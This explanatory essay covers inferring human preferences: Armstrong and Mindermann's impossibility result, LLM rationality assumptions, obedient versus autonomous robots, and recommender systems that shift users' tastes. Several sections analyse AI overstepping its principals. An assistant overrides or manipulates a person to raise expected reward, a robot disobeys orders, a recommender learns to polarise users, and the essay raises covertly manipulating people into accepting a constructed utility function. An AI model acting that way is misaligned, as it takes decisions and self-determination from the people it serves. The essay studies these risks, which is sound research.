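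People also differ in what they consider sensible. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a 1974 experiment on Allais's problem, in which people disagreed about the rational answer and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule that separates what people want from the mistakes they make.

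This does not settle the matter, because human behaviour is very complex, and the sensible pair can be complex and still be the shortest description of it. If Nora's behaviour results from stable wants and flawed planning, the shortest program that generates it might compute it from those two parts. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would contain the sensible pair plus a little extra code.

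The argument also seems to prove too much, because it could be made about physics. Someone could replace the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe with an empty initial state and a "law" that lists everything that ever happens. Few physicists would give up Occam's razor because of this. But physicists have most of what they want if their theories predict correctly, including what would happen in experiments nobody runs. An AI can predict Nora's behaviour equally well without separating her wants from her mistakes, but it has to separate them to help her.

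The reversed pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false. If the sensible pair is the simplest, its reverse is at most slightly longer, and which of the two is shorter may depend on whether the programming language has a shorter command for finding a maximum or a minimum. A strict rule of always choosing the shortest program would still pick one of them, but the length of a command is a poor reason to conclude that Nora likes lunch. Rewriting a physics theory with a double negative makes no practical difference, but for an AI the choice between the two pairs decides whether Nora gets what she wants or the opposite.

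### Alice's full house

So far the AI has observed only what a person does. Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker hand to show what it could learn from how the person decides.

Alice is playing Texas Hold'em against Bob. The shared cards are the seven of hearts, the ten of clubs, the ten of spades, the queen of clubs and the king of diamonds. Alice holds two more kings, which gives her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. The chance of that would be 1 in 990 if his cards were random, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice could fold, but she calls, so the better hand will take the money.

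Alice may want the money, in which case she calls because the cards make her almost certain to win. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win a lot, in which case she calls because his confidence suggests he has the two tens. In this hand, one reward function is exactly the negative of the other, and Alice acts rationally under both, given how she estimates Bob's cards.

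Her decision procedure could show which explanation is right. One possible program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both output "call" here, but anyone who read the code would conclude that the first Alice wants money and the second wants Bob.

This only works if the names in the code mean what they seem to mean. A variable called "chance of winning" might hold something else, and a human brain has no labelled variables, so someone has to decide which patterns of activity represent Bob's cards, Alice's hopes or her guess about the odds. This is the symbol grounding problem, which also affected the attempt to define "asking a parent" for a machine. The degenerate explanations can also reappear here. An observer could label some trivial connection in Alice's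 brain "preferences" and treat everything else as the machinery that selects actions, which would make her a version of the indifferent Nora.

In practice, people would settle the question by watching Alice in other situations, such as a hand where she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work, but only because a human observer already assumes a lot about what people are like.

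### The assumptions people share

People often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake, even though the theorem applies to human observers too. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and were not learned from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For example, most people would assume that someone who groans after eating a second doughnut regrets it. Such judgements feel easy, but they could still be very hard to program, as other social skills are.

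A designer can write some of these assumptions by hand, such as the Boltzmann formula, which rules out planners that aim for the worst outcome. But an assumption can be too weak to be very useful. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves that if an AI assumes only that someone's choices approach the best possible over time, it can find her preferred action in each state but can't infer anything general about how she ranks the others. Assuming that she follows the Boltzmann formula gives the AI more information, but she could follow it perfectly only if she estimated the value of every action correctly.

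Armstrong later proposed a more systematic method. According to *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, the method starts from "partial preferences", which are simple comparisons a person makes within her own mental picture of a situation. It ranks them by how abstract they are, placing Nora's views about which of her preferences should count above her preference for lunch. It then combines them, starting with the most abstract. The method still assumes that these comparisons express what she wants and that the more abstract ones should guide the rest.

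### The same problem in economics

Economists have made such assumptions for much longer. The theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson developed in the first half of the twentieth century, infers what people want by assuming that they choose rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this as an approximation in many cases, but point out that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail.

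*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the corresponding problem in econometrics. Without additional assumptions, behaviour doesn't determine a person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor, so researchers fix some of these in advance. They may assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, or treat the reward as known and infer the beliefs. For example, they can set a serving player's reward at 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it.

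The problem also affects welfare economics, which uses people's choices to judge what would make them better off. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (Caliari and Petri, 2024) shows that a rational population and an irrational one can make the same choices in aggregate. In its example, half of the rational population prefers chicken to steak, half prefers steak, and everyone likes frogs' legs least. In the irrational population, each person switches between chicken and steak when frogs' legs appear on the menu, although nobody orders them.

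| Menu | Rational, first half | Rational, second half | Irrational, first half | Irrational, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken, steak | Chicken | Steak | Chicken | Steak |
| Chicken, steak, frogs' legs | Chicken | Steak | Steak | Chicken |

In both populations, an analyst who sees only the totals finds that half of the diners choose chicken from each menu. If the diners are rational, taking chicken off the menu harms the half who prefer it, but if they are irrational, the analyst can't say with confidence who prefers what.

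A small change in the diners' preferences would break the exact match in this example. If 51% of the rational diners preferred chicken, at least 2% of any population with the same totals would have to be rational. But near matches become easier to find as the number of options grows. Caliari and Petri prove that with five dishes, for any rational population there is an entirely irrational one whose choices are within four percentage points on every menu.

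Following individual diners from menu to menu would distinguish the two populations, so this problem is less severe than the one Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Even then, calling the switch a mistake requires an assumption. A diner might see frogs' legs on the menu as a sign of a good kitchen and so trust it with a steak.

### Asking people what counts as a mistake

Asking people directly what they want doesn't remove the need for assumptions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites the impossibility result as a difficulty for learning from demonstrations, which it contrasts with interactive feedback. But giving feedback is also something a person does, so it is part of π. If Nora says "I wish I'd gone to the café", the indifferent explanation still fits, because she could be someone who says that in that situation and doesn't care about lunch. An AI can take her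 remark as evidence of what she wants only if it assumes that people usually mean such things and are usually right about themselves.

That is a much smaller assumption than a full list of human biases, and most people would accept it. But people's judgements of their own values can change with something as minor as the order of the questions, and people don't notice all of their own biases. A developer would still have to decide which of Nora's answers to believe when they conflict.

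Designers can also try to change how people answer instead of changing the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) reports studies testing whether people can be led to express preferences in a way that fits the model more closely. This could make the system's assumption more accurate, but the designers still choose the assumption. They also have to make sure they change only how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves.

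### Taking the assumptions from a language model

Language models have learned from a lot of text in which people explain what others want and where they go wrong. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested what five models had learned from this text by comparing their predictions with people's actual choices between two gambles on 9,831 problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the gamble with the higher expected value. For people's actual choices, the correlation was 0.48. When asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, GPT-4o gave answers closer to what humans had chosen.

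The models did much better at judging preferences the way people do. They ranked 47 choices between groups of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking, and 0.87 when the items were electric shocks instead of sweets. Liu and colleagues explain why the models did better on this task by noting that people, like the models, assume others are more rational than they really are.

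This suggests that a language model can supply many of the assumptions people share, including mistaken ones. The models tested are now over two years old, and newer ones may predict gambles better. But the high correlation measures agreement with human observers, and nobody checked whether those observers were right about what the chooser wanted.

A language model doesn't refute the theorem either. Predicting what people would say about Nora is predicting behaviour, which doesn't require information about anyone's true preferences. The developer makes a normative assumption by treating those predicted judgements as the truth about her. This may be reasonable, and it takes far less work than writing the assumptions by hand, but the AI would inherit any widespread prejudice about what people like Nora really want.

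### Inferring one value from another

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, is more optimistic about how much an AI can infer. He starts from the problem that people have many preferences they never get a chance to show. For example, he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one. An AI that learned only from his behaviour towards scorpions would have no evidence of this preference.

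He argues that an AI can fill such gaps because people value many things as a means to others. In his example, Miriam gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. If an AI knows that she wants to avoid the flu and that she believes the vaccine works, it can infer that she values being vaccinated. It can also reason in the other direction. An ordinary utility function doesn't support these inferences because it records how much she values each outcome but not why.

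De Font-Reaulx proposes that the value of an outcome *o* is

V(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + Σ Impact(*o*, *x*)

Here *r*(*o*) is what the outcome *o* is worth in itself, and the sum runs over the other outcomes *x* that *o* affects. Impact is the difference *o* makes to the expected value of *x*. Suppose having the flu is worth −10 to Miriam and not having it is worth 0. If she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 30% to 10%, being vaccinated is worth −1 − (−3) = 2 to her. If she thought she was already immune, being vaccinated would be worth nothing to her.

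If many values follow from a few basic ones in this way, a sensible explanation of someone's behaviour could be much shorter than it looks, which counts somewhat against Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture. But the relations between the values don't determine which are positive and which are negative. Suppose the flu is worth +10 to Miriam and every other value in the network changes sign too, so that being vaccinated is worth 1 − 3 = −2. All the relations still hold, and with the reversed planner she still gets vaccinated. To exclude this version of Miriam, de Font-Reaulx openly assumes that people generally act to get what they value, which is a normative assumption about the planner.

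With that assumption, his method could help an AI extend a few well-established values to situations nobody has faced, such as a new kind of catastrophe. He leaves open what an AI should do when someone's values depend on a false belief. He describes a person who smokes only because he wrongly thinks it barely affects his health. An AI could help him get cigarettes, which he wants now, or act on what he would want if he knew the risks. Even if the AI knew all his behaviour, beliefs and other values, someone might still need to tell it whether to follow his current preference or his informed one.

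## An assistant that overrides the person it serves

Nora's behaviour is consistent with opposite preferences even when nobody interferes with it. An AI that can change her behaviour can also make her act as if she had different preferences. In an appendix to their work on inferring preferences, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI trying to serve someone could often gain by taking control of her, and certainly would if she were irrational.

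### Three explanations of a changed person

The AI in Armstrong and Mindermann's model makes one decision. It can leave a person alone, or it can pick a reward function, Rᵃ, and make her behave exactly like someone who wants to maximise Rᵃ. They don't model how it does this, but they mention manipulative advertising, propaganda, drugs and forced brain surgery, and treat them all as ways of overriding a person's reward function.

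Suppose Nora wants a job she would enjoy. Her assistant can leave her alone or make her behave as if her only goal were praise for her cover letters. Assume for now that she pursues the job perfectly when left alone. Three combinations of a planner and a reward function fit her behaviour in both situations.

| Explanation | What Nora wants after the change | Why she now seeks praise |
|---|---|---|
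| Her wants have changed | Praise | She rationally pursues what she wants |
| The control happens to suit her | Praise | The assistant controls her behaviour and, by coincidence, makes her do what she now wants |
| The assistant has overridden her | A job she would enjoy | The assistant controls her behaviour |

If Nora still wanted the job and still chose rationally, she would act the same in both situations, so her behaviour rules out that combination. In the explanations where she now wants praise, she has what Armstrong and Mindermann call a "twisted" reward function, which rewards getting the job if the assistant leaves her alone and getting praise if it doesn't. We can't tell from Nora's behaviour whether her reward function is twisted, because all three explanations predict that behaviour exactly.

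### Using regret to detect overriding

Armstrong and Mindermann say that an AI overrides a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour leads to high regret by that function. Let V\*(R) be the most reward Nora could get by her original reward function R, and V(R | πᵃ) the reward she gets by R once she behaves as Rᵃ requires. The regret from taking control is

V\*(R) − V(R | πᵃ)

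The numbers for Nora are illustrative. Suppose the highest score she can get on R is 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1, and living for praise lowers her score to 0.5. The regret is then 0.1. Armstrong and Mindermann don't say how much regret counts as high.

This definition can distinguish an informative advertisement from a manipulative one that sells just as well. A system that counts only sales may infer that people like both products. If we know the buyers' reward function, regret is low when they learned from the advertisement about something they wanted and high when it tricked them into buying.

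The result depends on the reward function. Suppose a life of praise is worth 1 under Rᵃ. Under the twisted reward function, taking control is worth 1 to Nora and leaving her alone 0.6, so leaving her alone has a regret of 0.4. Regret can show that the assistant has overridden her only if we first assume that she still wants the job.

The definition also has no neutral starting point, so even leaving a person alone can count as overriding them. Suppose Nora often gives in to temptation and achieves only 0.4 on her own, while the assistant could make her pursue the job perfectly and reach 0.6. Leaving her alone then has a regret of 0.2, while making her live for praise has a regret of only 0.1. By this definition, leaving her alone overrides her more than making her live for praise does, which is the opposite of what most people would say.

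### When taking control pays

A sensible AI would think it very unlikely that Nora wants praise just because it made her act that way. Let ε be the probability it gives to the twisted reward function, which leaves 1 − ε for R. If Nora is rational, leaving her alone is worth V\*(R) either way, because the two functions agree in that case. If the assistant takes control, it gets V\*(Rᵃ) with probability ε and V(R | πᵃ) otherwise. Taking control therefore pays when

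ε V\*(Rᵃ) + (1 − ε) V(R | πᵃ) > V\*(R)

Let ε = 0.05, V\*(R) = 0.6 and V\*(Rᵃ) = 1. If Nora can live for praise and still find nearly as good a job, so that her true reward falls only to 0.59, taking control is worth 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.59 = 0.6105. This is more than 0.6, so the assistant takes control. If her true reward falls to 0.5, taking control is worth 0.525, so the assistant doesn't.

Rearranging the condition gives the largest loss of true reward the assistant will accept:

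V\*(R) − V(R | πᵃ) < (ε / (1 − ε)) × (V\*(Rᵃ) − V\*(R))

Here the limit is about 0.021. Lowering ε to 0.01 reduces it to about 0.004, but the limit reaches zero only if ε does. The assistant also chooses Rᵃ, so it can search for a goal that is very easy to satisfy and barely interferes with R. Armstrong and Mindermann think it very plausible that such a goal exists, though they don't prove it. They compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance that God exists justifies belief because the reward would be so great.

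This problem arises even if the assistant can't rig its learning process. The twisted reward function is a fixed hypothesis about what Nora wants in each situation, and the assistant only chooses the situation. In Armstrong's example of forced heroin, the AI was certain of such a hypothesis, but here the problem arises even if the assistant gives it a probability of only 5%.

The calculation generously assumes that the assistant can produce any behaviour without penalty and that ε stays the same however odd the goal it picks. A prior that gave odder goals a much lower probability would remove many of the gains. The calculation also adds rewards from two different functions, so their scales matter. If a life of praise were worth 0.7 instead of 1, the assistant would leave Nora alone even in the case where her true reward falls only to 0.59. Nora would behave the same under either scale, so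 the assistant can't learn the right one by watching her.

### Taking over from someone who makes mistakes

If Nora is irrational, the assistant can have a reason to override her even when it has no doubt about what she wants. Suppose it knows R exactly, so ε = 0, but she achieves a reward of only 0.4 on her own. The assistant can pick R itself as her new goal and make her pursue it perfectly, which raises her reward to 0.6. The table compares this with the earlier options when ε = 0.05.

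| What the assistant does | Value if Nora is rational | Value if Nora achieves 0.4 on her own |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Makes her pursue the job perfectly | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Makes her live for praise, at a small cost to R | 0.6105 | 0.6105 |
| Makes her live for praise, at a larger cost to R | 0.525 | 0.525 |

Every way of taking control now beats leaving her alone, even making her live for praise at the larger cost, which the assistant would have rejected if she had been rational.

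The assistant could make Nora better at getting what she wants by offering to order her café lunch before she leaves home, or by operating on her brain. In this model, the two are equally good if they lead to the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the model doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination. The omission matters even if Nora is rational. Making her pursue the job perfectly is worth 0.6, the same as she would achieve on her own, so the assistant has no reason to prefer leaving her alone.

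A designer could try to add self-determination by letting Nora's reward function depend on whether the assistant has taken control. If losing control lowers her reward by 0.3, then making an irrational Nora pursue the job perfectly is worth 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so the assistant doesn't take over and her reward stays at 0.4. If losing control lowers it by only 0.1, the assistant takes over. Someone therefore has to decide how much self-determination is worth and which kinds of influence take it away. They can't use regret to decide which kinds do, because leaving Nora alone can count as overriding her by that measure.

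### Should a robot do as it is told?

A robot can also take control in a milder way, by ignoring an order. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always obeys with one that uses all of a person's orders so far to work out what she wants, then does what seems best for her. In each round, the person orders an action and the robot decides what to do. The reward is a weighted sum of the action's features, and only the person knows the weights.

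Suppose Nora asks a robot to fetch her food each day. A café lunch is worth 10 to her and a doughnut 6. She orders the lunch eight times in ten and the doughnut twice, by random mistake. A robot that obeys every order gives her an average value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2. A robot that infers her preferences works out, after enough orders, that she prefers the lunch. It then brings lunch every day, disobeying one order in five, and gives her an average value of 10. Milli and colleagues call the extra 0.8 the robot's autonomy advantage.

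"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that the best possible robot is never worse on average than an obedient one, and that it always obeys only if the person is perfectly rational. If a robot infers a person's preferences from her orders and its estimate converges on the truth, it eventually follows only the orders that are best for her. The more mistakes she makes, the larger its eventual advantage over an obedient robot, but the longer it takes to learn, because her orders are less informative. Armstrong and Mindermann call their own result the darker side of this argument. If serving an irrational person well sometimes means disobeying her, it may also mean taking control away from her.

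These proofs assume that the robot has the right model of the person. Suppose Nora orders at the shop door, where temptation makes her choose the doughnut eight times in ten. The obedient robot now earns 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8. A robot that treats her mistakes as random concludes that she prefers doughnuts, brings one every day and earns only 6. It would have done better to obey, even though most of her orders were mistakes.

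Milli and colleagues also simulated a different error, in which the robot's model omits some of the features a person cares about. Suppose three jobs score −1, 0 and 1 on both salary and prestige. Whatever weights the robot gives these features, the middle job never comes out as the single best. If Nora picks it for its short commute and the robot's model doesn't include commuting, the robot won't follow her order. In simulations with ten options and ten features, robots that lacked some features disobeyed too often and could end up doing worse than an obedient robot. Adding irrelevant features made a robot more obedient, and it still eventually reached the full advantage. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots models with too many features rather than too few.

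Milli and colleagues also propose a way for a robot to detect missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and, for each, checks whether it would have made the same choice after learning from that order alone. A robot that picks the weights under which the order is most probable should nearly always agree with the person at this stage. If it often disagrees, its model probably lacks something she cares about, so it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this helped robots with missing features and did not harm the others. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should make them err towards obedience in the meantime.

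A robot that ignores Nora's order still leaves her able to repeat it, complain or switch to another robot. If the robot overrides her instead, its test for missing features may stop working. The test checks for orders that the robot can't explain using its model. If the robot has made Nora live for praise, and its model includes praise, it can easily explain her orders.

### The thermostat

So far we have assumed that there is a true reward function R by which to judge what the assistant does to Nora. The researcher Charlie Steiner argues that people don't have such a function, any more than a thermostat does.

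A thermostat has a temperature sensor, a dial and a switch that turns on the furnace when the house is too cold. You could say that it wants the house to be at the temperature on the dial. But if someone blocks the vents to the upper floor, the thermostat doesn't try to clear them. It now acts as if it wants only the lower floor to be warm. A description that covers both situations has to be more mechanical, such as "it wants to send a signal when one voltage is lower than another", and there the word "wants" adds nothing to the physics.

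Steiner applies the same reasoning to himself. In the environment where humans evolved, he would have acted like someone who wants fresh fruit and vegetables. If you add Doritos, he eats those instead, so a better description is that he wants whatever tastes good. If you pump heroin into his brain, he acts as if he wants more heroin, and predicting this requires some knowledge of anatomy and chemistry. Each description works in some situations, and he sees no reason to think any one of them captures his true values.

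If Steiner is right, the assistant can't discover whether Nora's wants changed or whether it overrode her. A chemical description could cover her behaviour before and after the change without mentioning wants or overriding. He doesn't conclude that people's wants are unimportant. He thinks an AI has to learn a way of describing people's beliefs and desires that is useful for helping them, and may have to learn from people how they describe one another. He also expects these descriptions to fail when an AI searches through possible worlds very different from those they were made for.

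Jessica Taylor replied that whoever builds an AI already treats themselves as wanting something, since otherwise they would have no reason to build it. A model of people as mechanisms that respond to stimuli would also fail to predict that someone would write an essay comparing people to thermostats. She thinks a model rich enough to predict its own invention would have to treat at least some people as agents. It is also often easier to predict what someone will achieve than how. You can expect the chess champion Garry Kasparov to beat a random opponent because he wants to win and plays well, even if you can't predict a single move.

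Steiner agreed that people want things in the everyday sense, but he objected to the idea that a person's physical state determines one privileged set of wants. Taylor largely accepted this objection, at least until much more work is done in psychology and philosophy, but she thought the practical problems might be manageable. For example, if someone's wants vary over time, an AI could act on what she wants now. Taylor's reply shows that a designer can't avoid talking about wants, but it doesn't identify one correct R for the assistant to use.

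Another reader objected that people, unlike thermostats, can examine their own desires. Steiner answered that introspection is good at producing statements about what we want but less good at producing a utility function over states of the world. In the heroin case, what someone says she wants may also change along with her behaviour.

A later online discussion compared values to a computer-generated apple on a television screen. There is no real apple, but you can still learn about it and predict where a spot on its skin will appear next. If half the screen turns blue, you conclude that the television has broken, not that the apple has changed colour. Similarly, people may be able to recognise that something has interfered with their values even if those values aren't stored anywhere. A critic replied that without a real apple, nothing determines whether the blue half is a fault or part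 of the picture. For example, some people would gladly spend their lives in a machine that gave them perfect experiences, while the idea horrifies others. The critic saw no evidence that could show which group had misunderstood its values.

### The cat on the keyboard

An AI also has to know which events count as evidence of what a person wants. In *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too*, John Wentworth imagines an AI that tries to learn what someone wants from what they type. The AI could seize the keyboard, or a cat could walk across it and the AI might treat the result as an instruction. If a programmer filters out the cat, the filter may also remove confusing but important messages from the person. A microphone would eventually run into similar trouble. Wentworth concludes that no channel carries all of a person's output and nothing else, so making the AI uncertain about which channel is the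 right one doesn't solve the problem.

People are also part of the world that the AI acts on. If it uses an image-recognition network to recognise a human, it could drug or replace her without the network detecting the change. People also change themselves. They often drink precisely to lower their inhibitions, which complicates things for a designer who wants an AI to ignore what people decide while drunk. They may sincerely regret the evening the next morning, partly because of social pressure, and then drink again the following weekend. An assistant that stopped Nora from drinking could be protecting her usual wants or overriding her decision to set them aside for a few hours.

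Wentworth also notes that people often dislike being forced into a choice even when they would have made it anyway. The overriding model leaves out this dislike when it gives a rational Nora the same 0.6 whether or not the assistant controls her.

One commenter thought common sense would solve most of these problems. An AI needs common sense for most useful tasks, and anyone with common sense knows that a cat's typing isn't an instruction. Toddlers often take words too literally but learn not to, and the commenter saw no reason why a machine couldn't do the same. Designers would still have to make sure the AI used its common sense when interpreting instructions and wasn't trying to deceive them.

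Wentworth replied that common sense doesn't help if the AI's goal refers to the keyboard itself. Such an AI would recognise that the cat was typing, but its goal would give it no reason to treat that input differently. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o judges people's preferences much as other people do, which supports the commenter's view that machines can learn this kind of judgement. But the finding doesn't show that a machine will act on the judgement once its reward depends on something else.

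Another commenter argued that designers can create a channel for what a person says but can't make it tamper-proof. On this view, the keyboard is a usable source of evidence until the AI has both a way and a reason to interfere with it.

### Constructing a reward function

If people have no true reward function R to discover, a designer could construct one that is good enough. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes Armstrong's research agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the work of inferring preferences, while people supply the assumptions and the method for combining those preferences.

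He starts from the partial preferences described earlier, which compare situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor. He hopes these comparisons will get around his impossibility result because they are part of a person's mental pictures, not her behaviour.

Nobody has a mental picture of every situation, so the AI would have to ask about imaginary ones. Armstrong wants these questions to be short, because a long conversation could create new preferences. The AI then groups similar answers, weights them and adds them up. Preferences about preferences can raise or lower the weights. For instance, Nora prefers the doughnut to her lunch by 1 at the shop door, but prefers the lunch by 0.5 at home. With equal weights, the total favours the doughnut by 0.5. If Nora would rather not give in to temptation, and this reduces the weight of her preference at the door to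 one fifth, the total favours the lunch by 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

The method would also correct some factual mistakes. If a person wants to date someone because they wrongly think it would make them happy and respected, the AI would give weight to their wish for happiness and respect and steer them away from the relationship. But the method would not correct bad values. Armstrong says that a selfish or bigoted person's reward function would be selfish or bigoted too.

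He also expects people to object when a machine tells them what they really prefer, and he suggests involving them in the construction to make them more likely to accept the result. He adds that designers who were confident the result was safe might even want the AI to subtly manipulate people into accepting it. A reader asked why the AI shouldn't let people rebel and change their minds, since they would trust it less if they discovered the manipulation. Such manipulation would also bring back the original problem, because the AI would be changing Nora to fit a reward function that its designers admit is constructed.

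In *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, Steiner supports the aim but thinks the plan relies on too many hand-designed parts. He notes that researchers long tried to build image recognition from human-designed features, then succeeded with large models, more computing power and almost no such features. He also suspects that finding the partial preferences is most of the difficulty, because the AI has to work out the mental picture behind each answer. He doesn't trust people's views about how to combine preferences, because acting on them could be disastrous.

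A commenter argued that this is the familiar machine-learning problem of generalising from examples, and that people learn the values of foreigners without having identical brains. An AI could come up with every plausible interpretation of what it has learned, find cases where they conflict, and ask people about those cases. Steiner replied that an AI can get better at predicting answers to familiar questions without getting better at unfamiliar ones, or learning to give better answers than the people who taught it. For example, someone who wants to stay healthy and someone who wants to keep her present organs may make the same choices today, but the first might be happy to become a cyborg and the second would not. He also doubted that people could reliably answer questions about such distant possibilities.

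### Norms for an assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and three colleagues, proposes that an AI should instead follow norms suited to its role, and that the people affected should negotiate those norms. A general-purpose assistant would aim to do what a good assistant does, rather than whatever best satisfies its user's preferences.

Current practice already partly fits the proposal. Developers often ask RLHF annotators which of two responses is more helpful, harmless or truthful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the answers are judgements about how well a response meets a standard, and may differ from what the annotators would want for themselves. They see preferences as evidence from which a model learns the standard.

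They suggest that a good assistant doesn't assume it knows exactly what its user wants. It helps her understand a hard choice without trying to optimise her life or pretending to know which option is best. It lets her values develop through exploration and reflection without manipulating them, and may refuse to help her harm others. Such an assistant wouldn't take control of Nora to raise her reward from 0.4 to 0.6. It might point out that her evening job searches keep ending in online shopping and leave the decision to her. As with an obedient robot, this restraint leaves her worse off whenever the assistant knows better than she does.

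Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also consider removing the incentive to steer users towards easier requests. Suppose an assistant earns 0.6 when Nora asks for a better letter and 1 when she asks for praise. If it adds up its rewards across requests, it gains 0.4 by persuading her to ask for praise, even if it carries out every request faithfully. They propose an assistant that ranks different ways of fulfilling the same series of requests but doesn't compare outcomes across different series. It would try to improve the letter when asked to, but wouldn't prefer to be asked for praise instead. The calculation that made overriding worthwhile depended on the kind of comparison this assistant doesn't make, between how well Nora does by Rᵃ and how well she does by R. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is unclear how to build such an assistant at scale.

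An assistant that follows norms must still distinguish help from manipulation. To let Nora's values grow without manipulating her, it needs to know which changes are acceptable, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that this isn't obvious. People also disagree about norms, and if most annotators overlook a form of discrimination, a model trained on their judgements will probably cause harm.

They suggest training assistants on people's judgements of what ideal assistance looks like. The assistant would then learn from what Nora and others think an assistant should do, rather than from what Nora wants, but it can influence those judgements too. If it has persuaded Nora that a good assistant is always encouraging, she will sincerely rate its praise as good assistance.

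## Recommender systems that change what their users like

Many people already use recommender systems, which learn what they like and may also change it. These systems choose the videos, posts or articles each person sees, usually to increase engagement, such as clicks, likes or viewing time. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, describe a growing trend from recommenders that aim only for the next click to ones that use reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement. Such a system can increase engagement by shifting its users' preferences so that they are easier to satisfy.

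### Two days of videos

Suppose an app offers Nora one video a day and earns a point if she watches it. She watches 50% of the cooking videos it offers and 30% of the angry political ones. If it offers her a political video on the first day, she becomes more interested in such videos, and her chance of watching one the next day rises to 90%.

| First day | Second day | Expected points |
|---|---|---|
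| Cooking | Cooking | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Cooking | Political | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 |
| Political | Cooking | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 |
| Political | Political | 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 |

An app that maximises its total over both days offers political videos. It gives up 0.2 points on the first day and gains 0.4 on the second. An app that maximises only its points from the next video offers cooking on the first day. Nora's tastes then stay the same, so it offers cooking again on the second.

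The second app has less incentive to change Nora's tastes, but it can still change them by accident. If she had watched 55% of political videos from the start, the app would have offered them because they were already popular with her, and her tastes would have shifted anyway. But the app wouldn't give up any views to cause that shift.

In their 2024 work on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of the example. In their simplified world, a person has two possible sets of preferences, and an AI can move her from the first to the second but not back. If the AI can earn more per step after the change than it ever could without it, then changing her is the best policy over a long enough period, even if the AI earns less at first. If Nora ignored political videos for the first ten days, the app would lose 5 points, but it would then gain an extra 0.4 points a day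 and make up the loss in another 13 days.

Planning ahead can also prevent harm. Suppose a misleading headline gets Nora to watch 70% of the time, but afterwards she trusts the app less and watches only 20% of whatever it offers. An app that considers only the next video uses the headline, because 0.7 is more than the 0.5 it expects from a cooking video. Over a 30-day month, using the headline on the first day would earn 0.7 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.5 points, compared with 15 for cooking videos. An app that plans a month ahead therefore avoids the headline, at least until the month is nearly over. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer planning periods partly to avoid clickbait of this kind. They conclude that no choice of planning period removes every incentive to influence people.

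### Polarising simulated users

In the example, the app can already predict how Nora will change, but a real system would have to learn this from her clicks. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses simulated users to test whether a learning algorithm could do this. The recommender offers a user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point for each click. A strongly left-wing user starts by clicking on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others.

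Kasirzadeh and Evans built in one kind of influence. Whenever a left-wing or right-wing user sees a post from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on posts from their own side rises on average, up to a maximum of 75%. The researchers based this on evidence that seeing opposing views can polarise social media users, but describe their version as greatly simplified.

The recommender was trained with Q-learning on five users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. For most of the first quarter of a session with left-wing users, it showed them left-wing and centrist posts, which revealed their politics. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing posts, although they rarely clicked on them. In the second half it showed them mostly left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It followed the same pattern with right-wing users, with left and right swapped.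 It showed the centrist user, whom it could not polarise, posts that user already liked. The results were similar for four users who were not included in the training.

Polarising users brought in little extra reward. A simple rule that offered posts at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with the source that had done best, brought in a similar amount. The algorithm still learned to polarise users each time the researchers retrained it. They chose a basic form of Q-learning because it provably approaches the best policy, so even a tiny advantage is enough for it to learn a behaviour. Large platforms use versions based on neural networks, which have no such guarantee and might miss a small gain.

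Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most remedies for reward tampering don't work here. The recommender's reward function, one point per click, stays as its designers wrote it. The user is part of the world the system acts on, just as the teacher is for the agent rewarded for smiles. Counterfactual rewards, for example, protect the way an agent learns its goal. They rely on the assumption that the hidden facts about what the user wants don't affect later events, but a recommender learns only from users' responses, which depend on their hidden opinions.

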